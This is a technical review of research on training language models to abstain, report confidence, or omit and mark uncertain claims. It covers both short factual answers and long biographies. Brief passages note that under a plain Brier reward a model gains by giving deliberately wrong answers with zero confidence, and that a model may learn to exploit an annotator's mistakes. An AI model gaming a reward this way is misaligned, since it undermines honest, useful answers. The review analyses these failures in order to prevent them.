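KARL, developed by Gao and colleagues, sorts questions during training instead of beforehand. If any response in the group the model generates for a question is correct, the question counts as solvable for that update. A correct answer then earns 1 point, and an abstention or a wrong answer loses 1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. Because the model generates a new group of responses each time, a question can change from unsolvable to solvable as the model improves.

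The rule is lenient, like the one-in-ten rule described earlier. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. The group size therefore partly replaces the penalty in determining how lenient the training is.

Gao and colleagues found that the fixed ternary reward often pushes a model towards abstaining too early. At the start of training, most of the groups that could influence abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so they all favoured abstaining. With a batch size of 64, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All rewards in a group were then equal, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

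To avoid this, KARL has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions do not affect training. The other half use the KARL reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all the questions use the KARL reward. When the first stage used only the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward.

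The table gives right and wrong answers after training on Natural Questions. BioASQ and TriviaQA were not in the training data.

| Test | Llama, ternary reward | Llama, KARL | Qwen, ternary reward | Qwen, KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |
| TriviaQA | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 |
| BioASQ | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 |
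| ARC | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 |

KARL gave more right answers in all eight comparisons, but also more wrong ones. It scores higher on Gao and colleagues' reliability measure in every comparison except ARC with Qwen, but that score can rise when wrong answers replace abstentions. On Natural Questions with Qwen, KARL scores 51.3 and the ternary reward 26.0, even though KARL's share of right answers is only 14.4 points higher and its share of wrong answers is 19.1 points higher. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, KARL does worse in that comparison and better in the other seven. With a penalty of 3, it does better in only two. KARL is therefore a good choice when over-abstention is the main worry, but not when wrong answers are much worse than abstentions.

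### Collapse into total abstention

Like Llama in the earlier run, Qwen3 1.7B abstained on everything when Mohamadi and colleagues trained it on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Abstention as an Action*.

They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. Let *v* be a number the model computes for a question, so that the probability of answering is *a* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If *p* is the chance that an answer would be right and *v*₀ is the gate's value before training, then the push on *v* from training is proportional to

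*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p*(1 + *L*) − *L* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The term *p*(1 + *L*) − *L* is the expected score of answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty, whose strength is β, and it pulls the gate back towards its original value. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

1. The training set contains many questions that the model usually gets wrong, so on average an answer loses points.
2. Each of these questions pushes the gate towards abstaining.
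3. The model uses many of the same parameters for every question, so the gate also closes on questions it can answer.
4. As *a* approaches zero, so does the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which multiplies both the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull. Neither can then reopen the gate quickly.

The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point, but here the penalty weakens as the model answers less often, which is when they need it.

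The average reward can rise during training even as the model collapses into abstaining on every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest, answering everything scores about −2.4 points per question. The best policy, which answers only the easy 20%, would score about 0.15, so in this example abstaining on everything achieves almost all the available improvement.

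In the proof, the model collapses only under three conditions: answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a gate whose input is bounded, and abstaining is a separate action that ends the response. Without the second condition, for example if each question had its own gate, the model would learn nearly the right threshold. The proof covers simplified models, not ordinary transformers, so experiments were needed to determine whether real models collapse.

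#### The experiment

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA questions in roughly the proportions of the example above. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. Instead of GRPO, they used a related algorithm for these runs that compares each reward with the average of the other rewards and does not divide by the standard deviation.

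The researchers tested the model on 500 held-out questions that it nearly always answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. The model had kept the knowledge, however. When the researchers forced it to answer the same questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of the main runs, the measured push from the reward was zero and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero.

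A single run with Qwen2.5 7B ended differently, with the model answering questions again. The model started out abstaining on about half the questions it could answer, and its gate also closed by step 10. The median probability of answering stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean was only 0.65 at the end, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. The theory predicts that the gate will eventually reopen, but one run isn't enough to tell how long that usually takes, and few developers would continue a run that had produced only abstentions for thousands of steps.

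Collapse may be harder to produce in practice than under this design. Che and colleagues built the training mix to meet their first condition, used models from one family, and restricted the first token to two choices. They did not test a model that abstains in its own words.

#### A penalty that GRPO can erase

When answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions with a reward of 0 and one is a wrong answer with a penalty of 9. The mean is −9/8 and the standard deviation is 9√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6. It would be the same with a penalty of 1. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +√7.

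In such groups, GRPO behaves as if the penalty were always 1, so the answer threshold becomes 1/2. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82 would instead train the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, which avoids the problem.

#### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and TruthRL's. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, so the division by the standard deviation does not change its threshold. Its training questions may also not meet the first condition for collapse, since retrieved documents help the model answer more of them correctly. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward would not by itself rule out a collapse.

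The second point fits the results with documents, where the untrained Llama model got more CRAG questions right than wrong. It fits the closed-book results less well, because the model gave 44.5% wrong answers and 40.1% right ones before training, yet still answered 55% of the questions after TruthRL training. A penalty of 1 also does not prevent collapse by itself, since Gao's run with a batch size of 64 collapsed with that penalty. In the same paper, runs with larger batches and the same reward lost accuracy early on but did not collapse as completely, so the details of training seem to matter as much as the reward.

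To watch for collapse during training, a developer can repeat the forced-answer check described earlier, using a fixed set of questions that the model used to get right. If the model increasingly abstains on these questions but still answers them correctly when forced, easier training questions or a lower penalty would address the cause.

### Training a confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from the training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c*, its estimated chance of being right. When people use the model, the software shows the answer only if *c* is above the answer threshold. The same model can then serve users with different penalties without retraining.

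The reward has to make an honest confidence the best one. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and the usual choice is the Brier score. It charges (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected charge is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *c* = *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% costs an average of 0.21, while reporting 100% costs 0.30. A confidence of 70% would lead the system to answer at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 3.

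The Brier score alone has a serious flaw as a training reward. A model with a 30% chance of being right pays 0.21 on average even if its confidence is accurate. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports 0%, it pays nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), avoid this by also rewarding correctness. As Wei and colleagues give it, the reward is

*r* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

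When the model's stated confidence is accurate, this reward averages *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore gets more reward when it is right more often, and it no longer gains from deliberate errors. Near *p* = 0, though, *p*² is almost flat, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets little extra reward for a small improvement. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1, and they use 2.

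The researchers' own runs used the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with a coverage of 98% and a penalty of 0.05. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers used a trained probe to read confidence from each model's internal state, rather than having the model state it in words.

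This leaves open whether confidence stated in the model's response would work as well. Che and colleagues cite *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a model's stated confidence tracks how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is fully committed to it, so confidence based on commitment would miss these consistent errors, which semantic entropy also fails to detect. Training against labelled answers might correct this, since the reward heavily penalizes confident errors.

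Mohamadi and colleagues ran a partial test. They trained Qwen3.5 4B to state its confidence, using a reward like Damani's, and compared it on MATH with their models trained separately for each penalty. Its stated confidence tended to be higher for correct answers, but was also high for some wrong ones. At a penalty of 1, the confidence model got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong, close to the 87.6% and 6.3% of the model trained for that penalty. At a penalty of 10, with a confidence cut-off of 0.91, it got only 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

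Part of that gap arises because the theoretical cut-off assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate. At cut-offs of both 0.67 and 0.83, the confidence model got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong, so it seldom stated a confidence between them. With a penalty of 10, a cut-off of 0.83 would score about 23 points per hundred questions, compared with 17 at the theoretically correct 0.91 and 35 for the separately trained model. Developers who use stated confidence should therefore choose the cut-off on labelled questions. Mohamadi and colleagues also used the test problems to choose which saved version of each model to test, which is a limitation for both methods.

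### Labels in the reward

All these methods need labelled answers, because the reward depends on which responses are right. KARL also needs a label to decide whether a question is solvable, and a confidence reward needs one to set *y*. Unsolvable problems are a partial exception, because developers don't need an answer to know that the model should abstain. However, problems can be wrongly labelled as unsolvable. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that a language model had altered for them, and about 13% did not meet their criteria.

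Grading errors can also push a model towards abstaining, as in Wei's run with a rule-based grader. Che and colleagues had people recheck 3,600 answers graded by a program and found that it had often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Accuracy on the harder questions was about 23% by the program's grading and 30% to 35% after correction. Even at the corrected accuracy, answering every question in the training mix would have lost points on average, so the grading errors do not explain the collapse.

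## Why abstention has mostly been tested on short answers

Nearly all results so far come from questions that a model can answer with one fact. The table shows the training questions and the method for checking answers in five of the main studies.

| Study | Training questions | Answer | Test of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ParaRel, MMLU and three other sets | a few words or one option | match with the label |
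| Cheng and colleagues | TriviaQA | one fact | label appears in the response |
| Tjandra and colleagues | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ, SQuAD | a few words or one sentence | language model compares answer and label |
| Huang and colleagues (ConfQA) | DBpedia | one fact | language model compares answer and label |
| Wei and colleagues | CRAG | one fact | language model compares answer and label |

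Tjandra and colleagues call their single-sentence answers "long" but leave paragraphs and biographies to future work. Short-answer tests were still common in October 2026. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the models may reason at length, but the prompt tells them to answer with "a single entity, as concise as possible". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain when a question lacks information and then explain the problem, but also leaves open-ended settings to future work.

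Short answers make every step of this research easier, from sorting the questions to scoring the result.

### Long answers are partly right

A short answer states one fact, so the whole response is right or wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies and split each biography into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information. The average biography had between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims it did not.

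If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A model that had to abstain unless its whole answer was right would therefore withhold about 88% of its biographies, even though those would contain about 18 right claims on average.

Errors cluster in some responses, so more responses are entirely right than this calculation predicts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 4B on 100 prompts that called for long answers. Before they trained the model, its responses averaged 22.6 claims each, and 89.9% of all claims were right. If errors were independent, about 9% of the responses would be entirely right, but 38% were. (Some of those may be refusals, because the researchers counted a response with no claims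 as right.) If the other 62 responses were of average length, each contained about 19 right claims and fewer than four wrong ones. Withholding them would be worthwhile only if a wrong claim did more than about five times as much harm as a right one did good.

Short-answer tests can also miss errors that appear only in longer text. Min and colleagues found that claims were less accurate towards the end of a biography. They suggest that widely reported facts, such as nationality, tend to come first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

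### Labels don't cover a paragraph

To grade the answer to a short question, a grader needs only a list of acceptable answers. Tjandra and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the grader, giving it such a list and asking whether the tested model's answer meant the same as any item on it. For a long answer such as a biography, nobody can list every true statement that might appear, so a grader has to check each claim against a larger body of text.

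FActScore does this with Wikipedia. For each response,

score = (number of supported claims)/(number of claims),

and the model's FActScore is the average over the responses in which it did not abstain. In 2023, people checking the claims by hand gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based system PerplexityAI 71.5%.

LongFact extends this approach beyond biographies with prompts on 38 topics. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the accompanying checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split a response into individual facts and searches Google for evidence.

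A response can also be accurate but leave out something important. Min and colleagues' example is a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore doesn't penalise such omissions, but LongFact's score, F1@K, does. It combines precision (the share of claims that are supported) with recall (the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1).

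*K* affects how much a model gains by leaving out doubtful claims. *FactAlign* (2024) uses *K* = 100, so a response with 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones has precision 0.90, recall 0.18 and F1 0.30. Removing the unsupported claims raises F1 by only about 0.005, while doubling the length at the same precision raises it to 0.51. *FactAlign* also follows SAFE in adding an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible, and both choices favour long answers over cautious ones.

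### Samples of long text rarely match

Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. Ten biographies that each differ in some detail therefore form ten groups, which gives the highest possible entropy. The entropy is the same whether the biographies disagree only about minor dates or about the person's whole life, and it doesn't show which claims are unknown.

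Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating a biography one sentence at a time. This doesn't work well either, because the model could present the facts in several orders. One sample may continue with the person's family and the next with their profession, even if the model knows about both.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used five models from 2024 and 2025 to measure how well such scores predict the share of correct claims in a biography. A confidence score based on the semantic entropy of whole responses had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.47 with that share. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 when they scored each claim by how strongly the other samples supported it and averaged the results. Whole responses still carry some useful information, since BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, reached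 0.54 to 0.67 without splitting them into claims.

### Abstention is no longer one choice

On a short-answer question, a model either answers or abstains. In a biography with 20 claims, it can keep or omit each one, which allows more than a million versions, and it can also hedge claims.

The usual abstention scores don't capture these choices. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that existing automated metrics dealt only with full abstention. They suggest scoring partial abstention as a weighted sum of whether the response abstains and whether it answers, but the evaluator still has to choose the weights.

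Even full abstention is hard to score consistently. FActScore excludes abstentions, so a model that always abstains gets no score. Under Wang and colleagues' response-level accuracy, the same model would get 100%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore. FActScore alone does not show, for example, that ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies in their main test and InstructGPT only 0.5%.

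### The cost of checking

With 64 prompts and eight responses to each, one step of reinforcement learning produces 512 responses. Grading them takes 512 checks if the answers are short, but 10,240 if each answer contains 20 claims, plus 512 calls to a model that splits the answers into claims. Over 140 steps, the length of Wang and colleagues' main training runs, grading the long answers would mean checking about 1.4 million claims.

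Checking by hand is too expensive at this scale. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023, so a single step would cost about $2,000. A language model can check all the claims in a response in one call, but only if developers have a reference text that covers them. Otherwise, it has to search for evidence, often separately for each claim.

Budget limits affect evaluation too. *FactAlign* replaced Google Search with a Wikipedia search tool to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation was 0.82 for unsupported claims, which matter most for abstention.

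### Errors in splitting and checking

The score depends partly on how the software splits the text into claims. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model might leave as one claim although it contains several facts. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim, 1 out of 2 if the software separates the date from the place, and 2 out of 3 if it also separates the city from the country.

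Splitting an answer can also leave claims that make little sense alone. Human annotators in the FActScore study marked 8% to 15% of claims as irrelevant, depending on the system. Some of these relied on an earlier claim that was unsupported.

The checker also makes mistakes. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge claims without any reference text, it estimated InstructGPT's FActScore at 82.1%, almost twice the 42.5% based on human judgments. Giving ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia lowered the estimate to 47.6%. A smaller LLaMA model, combined with a second method based on word probabilities, came closer, with an estimate of 41.1%.

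However, a checker's average can be accurate even when many of its judgements are wrong, because false claims that it accepts cancel out true ones that it rejects. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the LLaMA checker did, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, so they did not fully cancel out. An accurate average is enough for ranking models, but training a model to omit particular claims requires accurate judgements of those claims. The best checker for ranking models may therefore produce poor training labels.

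An unsupported claim may also be true. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. In about a quarter of cases, the annotators had rejected the claim after reading the whole page, often because a fact they expected was missing. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his Wikipedia page did not mention. Another 10% were annotation errors, typically because the fact was on a different page. Training on these labels would teach a model to withhold true statements that Wikipedia omits.

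### Measuring uncertainty claim by claim

To train a model to abstain from part of an answer without labels, developers need an estimate of its uncertainty about each claim. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to get one from semantic entropy:

1. Split the response into factual claims.
2. Ask a language model to write questions to which each claim could be the answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three times, without the rest of the biography.
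4. Calculate the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and average it over the questions.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested its method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

The method did much worse when Bouchard and colleagues tried several versions of it on smaller claims. They tested five models on biographies and on a second set of questions about science and geography. The best question-based score in each case had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler method reached 0.67 to 0.79. It generates several full responses and, for each claim *s*, calculates

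confidence(*s*) = average probability that another response entails *s*.

If nine of ten other biographies clearly state that a person was born in Osaka and the tenth doesn't mention it, confidence in the claim is about 0.9.

Small claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, including comedian and writer, so different answers don't show that the model lacks knowledge. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The claims in Farquhar's work were larger, which may explain the better results. A suitable claim therefore has to be small enough to be simply true or false but large enough to support a question with one answer.

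The simpler method can also improve finished text. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the half of the claims with the lowest confidence raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter kept about 45 correct and five wrong ones, and removed about 27 correct and 23 wrong ones. The filter is worthwhile only if a wrong claim does at least about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the shorter text may seem more trustworthy than it is, because readers can't see what the filter removed.

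These scores rank claims better than they estimate probabilities, so developers would have to check some claims to choose a cut-off, as they do for short answers.

#### Questioning the model about its own text

Agreement between long responses can be misleading. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to fit. Other sampled biographies contain much the same story. But when asked separately about the profession, the model gives inconsistent answers.

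Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), looks for this inconsistency. It starts with five long responses and measures *S*, the share of them that support a claim. It then writes up to three questions about the claim, collects several answers to each without the original text, and asks the model what percentage of those answers contradict the claim or anything before it. If *X*ⱼ is the average contradiction for claim *j*, the weight for claim *i* is

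*W*ᵢ = Σ *X*ⱼ e^(−λ(*i* − *j*)), summed over *j* = 1 to *i*.

An early contradiction therefore also counts against later claims, but its effect fades with distance at a rate set by λ. The paper defines the final uncertainty as *S* × *W*. This can't be right as printed, because a claim that no response supported would have zero uncertainty. From the surrounding text, contradictions seem meant to reduce the confidence that comes from agreement.

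On biographies, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 across six models, compared with 0.833 for agreement alone. On LongFact topics, the figures were 0.740 and 0.723. Most of the gain on biographies came from the questions, since carrying contradictions forward added only 0.007 in a test on four of the models. Fan and colleagues excluded responses in which the model declined to answer, so their results don't show how the method would work with a model that already abstains.

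The extra questions take a lot of computation. For GPT-4o, 235 biographies produced 4,759 claims, 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers, or about 133 answers per biography. At that rate, a training step with 512 biographies would require about 68,000 additional answers.

Measuring only agreement would take much less compute in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm already generates a group of responses to each prompt. With eight responses, the software could compare each claim with the other seven responses, and Bouchard and colleagues found little benefit from using more than five. Each step would need about 72,000 comparisons, but a small entailment model could make them without generating any more text. But if all eight biographies contain the same invented career, this method would count it as knowledge.

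## Training long answers to leave out or mark what the model does not know

Even with a verdict on every claim in a long answer, developers have to decide what the model should do with the doubtful ones. In a made-up example, a model writes a short biography of a botanist named Clara Holm. It knows everything in the biography except the day and month of her birth, which it has guessed.

| What the model does with the date | Biography |
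|---|---|
| States the guess | Clara Holm was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus on 14 March 1902 and studied in Copenhagen. |
| Leaves it out | Clara Holm was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus and studied in Copenhagen. |
| Marks it in words | Clara Holm was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus, though I am not sure when, and studied in Copenhagen. |
| Marks it with a number | Clara Holm was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus on 14 March 1902 (30% confident) and studied in Copenhagen. |
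| Makes it less specific | Clara Holm was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus in 1902 and studied in Copenhagen. |
| Declines the whole | I don't know enough about Clara Holm to write her biography. |

Leaving out the whole date also removes the year, which the model could have given correctly. Declining to answer gives the reader no information, but it is the only option that doesn't require judging individual claims.

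### Leaving the claim out

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained the open models Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B to make fewer false claims. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography for truthfulness. They then paired biographies of the same person that had different scores, which gave up to 45 preference pairs per person, and used DPO to make the higher-scoring biography in each pair more likely.

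The first of two scores, FactTune-FS, is the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports, as judged by a small fine-tuned Llama model. The second, FactTune-MC, uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The biography's score is the average over its claims. If the model's answers about Holm's birthday varied widely, biographies without the date would tend to score higher.

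The second score measures how confidently the model answers the question, regardless of what the biography said. If a biography gives 1903 as the year but 17 of the 20 answers give 1902, the claim about 1903 still scores 0.85.

Llama 2's biographies of 59 other people averaged 12.2 right and 5.2 wrong claims after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled texts. Training on the Wikipedia scores changed this to 17.1 right and 2.0 wrong, and training on the model's own agreement changed it to 11.3 right and 2.1 wrong. Training on agreement removed about as many errors as training on the Wikipedia scores, but it didn't add right claims. On medical questions, however, training on agreement raised Llama 1's wrong claims from 6.3 to 6.9. People who checked Llama 1's biographies by hand put accuracy at 58% before training on the Wikipedia scores and 85% after. The trained models wrote in a plainer, less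 conversational style and sometimes gave facts out of chronological order.

Later work also used pairs. *FLAME* (2024) built biography pairs from FActScore in the same way. *Mask-DPO* (2025) took its verdicts from ANAH-v2, a model trained to annotate factual errors. A model trained on one annotator's verdicts may learn to exploit that annotator's mistakes, so *Mask-DPO* also used FActScore for evaluation.

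#### A reward for accurate claims

Preference pairs come from answers that the model gave before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO instead, so the grader scored the current answers of Llama 3.1 8B. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, its reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0).

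A badly formatted answer gets −1. The first term is the share of supported claims, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This is also useful because a single right claim then scores only 1/2, while 20 right claims score 20/21.

Considering the first term alone, adding a claim with a chance *p* of being right raises the expected reward only if

*p* > *F*/(*T* + 1).

The answer threshold for a new claim is therefore roughly the accuracy of the answer so far. It is about 50% for the original model, which averaged 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, and 86% for an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20. As training makes answers more accurate, the model needs to be more confident in a new claim for adding it to increase the reward.

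Across six sets of open-ended questions, training raised the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 29.0 and cut unsupported ones from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54% of the time. A version trained with DPO reached almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 38% of the time. The main model gained detail without a separate reward for it (λ = 0).

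The verdicts came from VeriScore, which checks claims against Google Search results. Checking a single answer originally took about two minutes. Running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, but the checking alone required 32 high-end GPUs.

#### A checklist of what the model can say

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from becoming accurate by saying little. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the base model and checked every claim against a copy of Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that prompt. They also trained a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true.

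The reward for a new answer then combines the share of checklist items it covers, the share of those items it gets right, and the average truth estimate of its claims. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from 2024, on questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
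| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truth estimate only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The truth estimate alone produced the most accurate answers but cut recall almost in half. The checklist alone made the answers slightly less accurate. This may be because the checklist, like the lenient sorting rules described earlier, accepts any fact that appears in at least one of the eight answers. It then rewards the model for stating that fact every time, even though the model may be guessing when it states similar facts about other subjects.

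Li and colleagues describe the training as needing no external retrieval, but this is true only of the reinforcement learning itself. The preparation, which took about 20 hours, used Wikipedia to determine which claims were true. During reinforcement learning, computing the reward took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on FActScore.

### Marking the claim as uncertain

Readers can't see what a model has left out, so *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains models to say what they don't know. GPT-4o splits a model's answer into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia or a web search. It then rewrites refuted claims as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when Clara Holm was born", and joins the claims back into a text.

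Too many admissions of uncertainty make a text tiresome, so LoGU caps them at a chosen share of the claims. Before training, Mistral 7B averaged 17.7 right and 27.9 wrong claims per biography. With a cap of 20%, a typical training target would keep the 17.7 right claims and turn about 4.4 of the wrong ones into admissions. It would leave out the other 23 or so, so LoGU teaches the model to omit claims as well as to mark them as uncertain.

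Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on these texts, followed by DPO. The DPO pairs rank the corrected text above the original, and the original above a version in which correct claims have been replaced with admissions of not knowing. This second ranking penalizes over-abstention on individual claims. DPO alone did not get the model to express uncertainty effectively.

The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Mistral 7B. The last column is the share of admissions that were specific and concerned a fact the model got wrong when asked directly. WildHallu contains subjects that people had asked chatbots about.

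| Test | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong / admitted | Justified admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 / 27.9 | 12.3 / 6.5 / 6.3 | 81% |
| WildHallu | 20.8 / 8.3 | 18.9 / 3.5 / 4.5 | 62% |
| LongFact | 28.4 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.1 / 5.4 | 55% |

On LongFact, answers stayed about as long after training but contained 23% fewer correct claims, although the paper concludes that training largely preserves the amount of information. Nearly half of the model's admissions of not knowing were vague or concerned facts it could supply. Like R-Tuning's one-attempt rule, the method treats a claim as unknown after a single wrong statement, so it may have counted some facts the model usually gets right as unknown.

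Prompting worked about as well as training on LongFact but much worse on biographies. Telling Mistral to express uncertainty left 1.9 wrong claims per LongFact answer, slightly fewer than the trained model's 2.1. On biographies, the same prompt left 22.3, against 6.5 after training. The prompted model also tended to be vague, saying for example that it had no detailed information about someone's early life, while the trained model more often named the missing fact. People rated answers with a 20% cap the most helpful and said it was useful to learn which important facts the model lacked. With a 60% cap, both helpfulness and fluency fell.

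The admissions also have to match what the model itself does not know. In the LoGU experiments, Llama 3 8B made 5.9 wrong claims per biography after training on texts made from Mistral's answers, compared with 4.8 after training on texts made from its own answers.

#### Confidence that a reader can use

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence, often percentages, which show how unsure the model is more precisely than "I am not sure" does. It judged these statements by how useful they were to a reader, simulated during training, who used the model's text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. A proper scoring rule then compared this forecast with the correct answer.

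For example, if a paragraph gives 14 March as Holm's birthday with 30% confidence, a reader who relies on it would assign that date a probability of about 30%. The paragraph is well calibrated if such 30% forecasts are correct about 30% of the time. The trained model also improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, with accuracy at least as good as that of strong baselines.

This method avoids grading the claims, but it still needs ground-truth labels, because the questions and answers come from ordinary question-answering data sets. The model learns to be honest about the parts of its text that those questions test.

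#### A confidence for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, attach a number to each claim. With their method, CURE, the model first reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on lists the model wrote itself, after a larger Llama model had corrected the confidences. VeriScore supplied the verdicts, and supported claims got a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones near 0.
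2. Reinforcement learning for relevant claims that someone could check and that match the model's reasoning.
3. DPO on pairs of lists with the same claims but different confidences, with the corrected confidences preferred.
4. GRPO for accuracy, with a reward that adds 0.4 for each right claim and subtracts 0.6 for each wrong one.

In the last step, the reward affects only the words of the claims, not their confidences. A claim is worth including when its chance of being right is above 0.6. Kang's short-answer reward has the same threshold. Unlike the threshold in Chen's reward, it doesn't depend on the rest of the answer.

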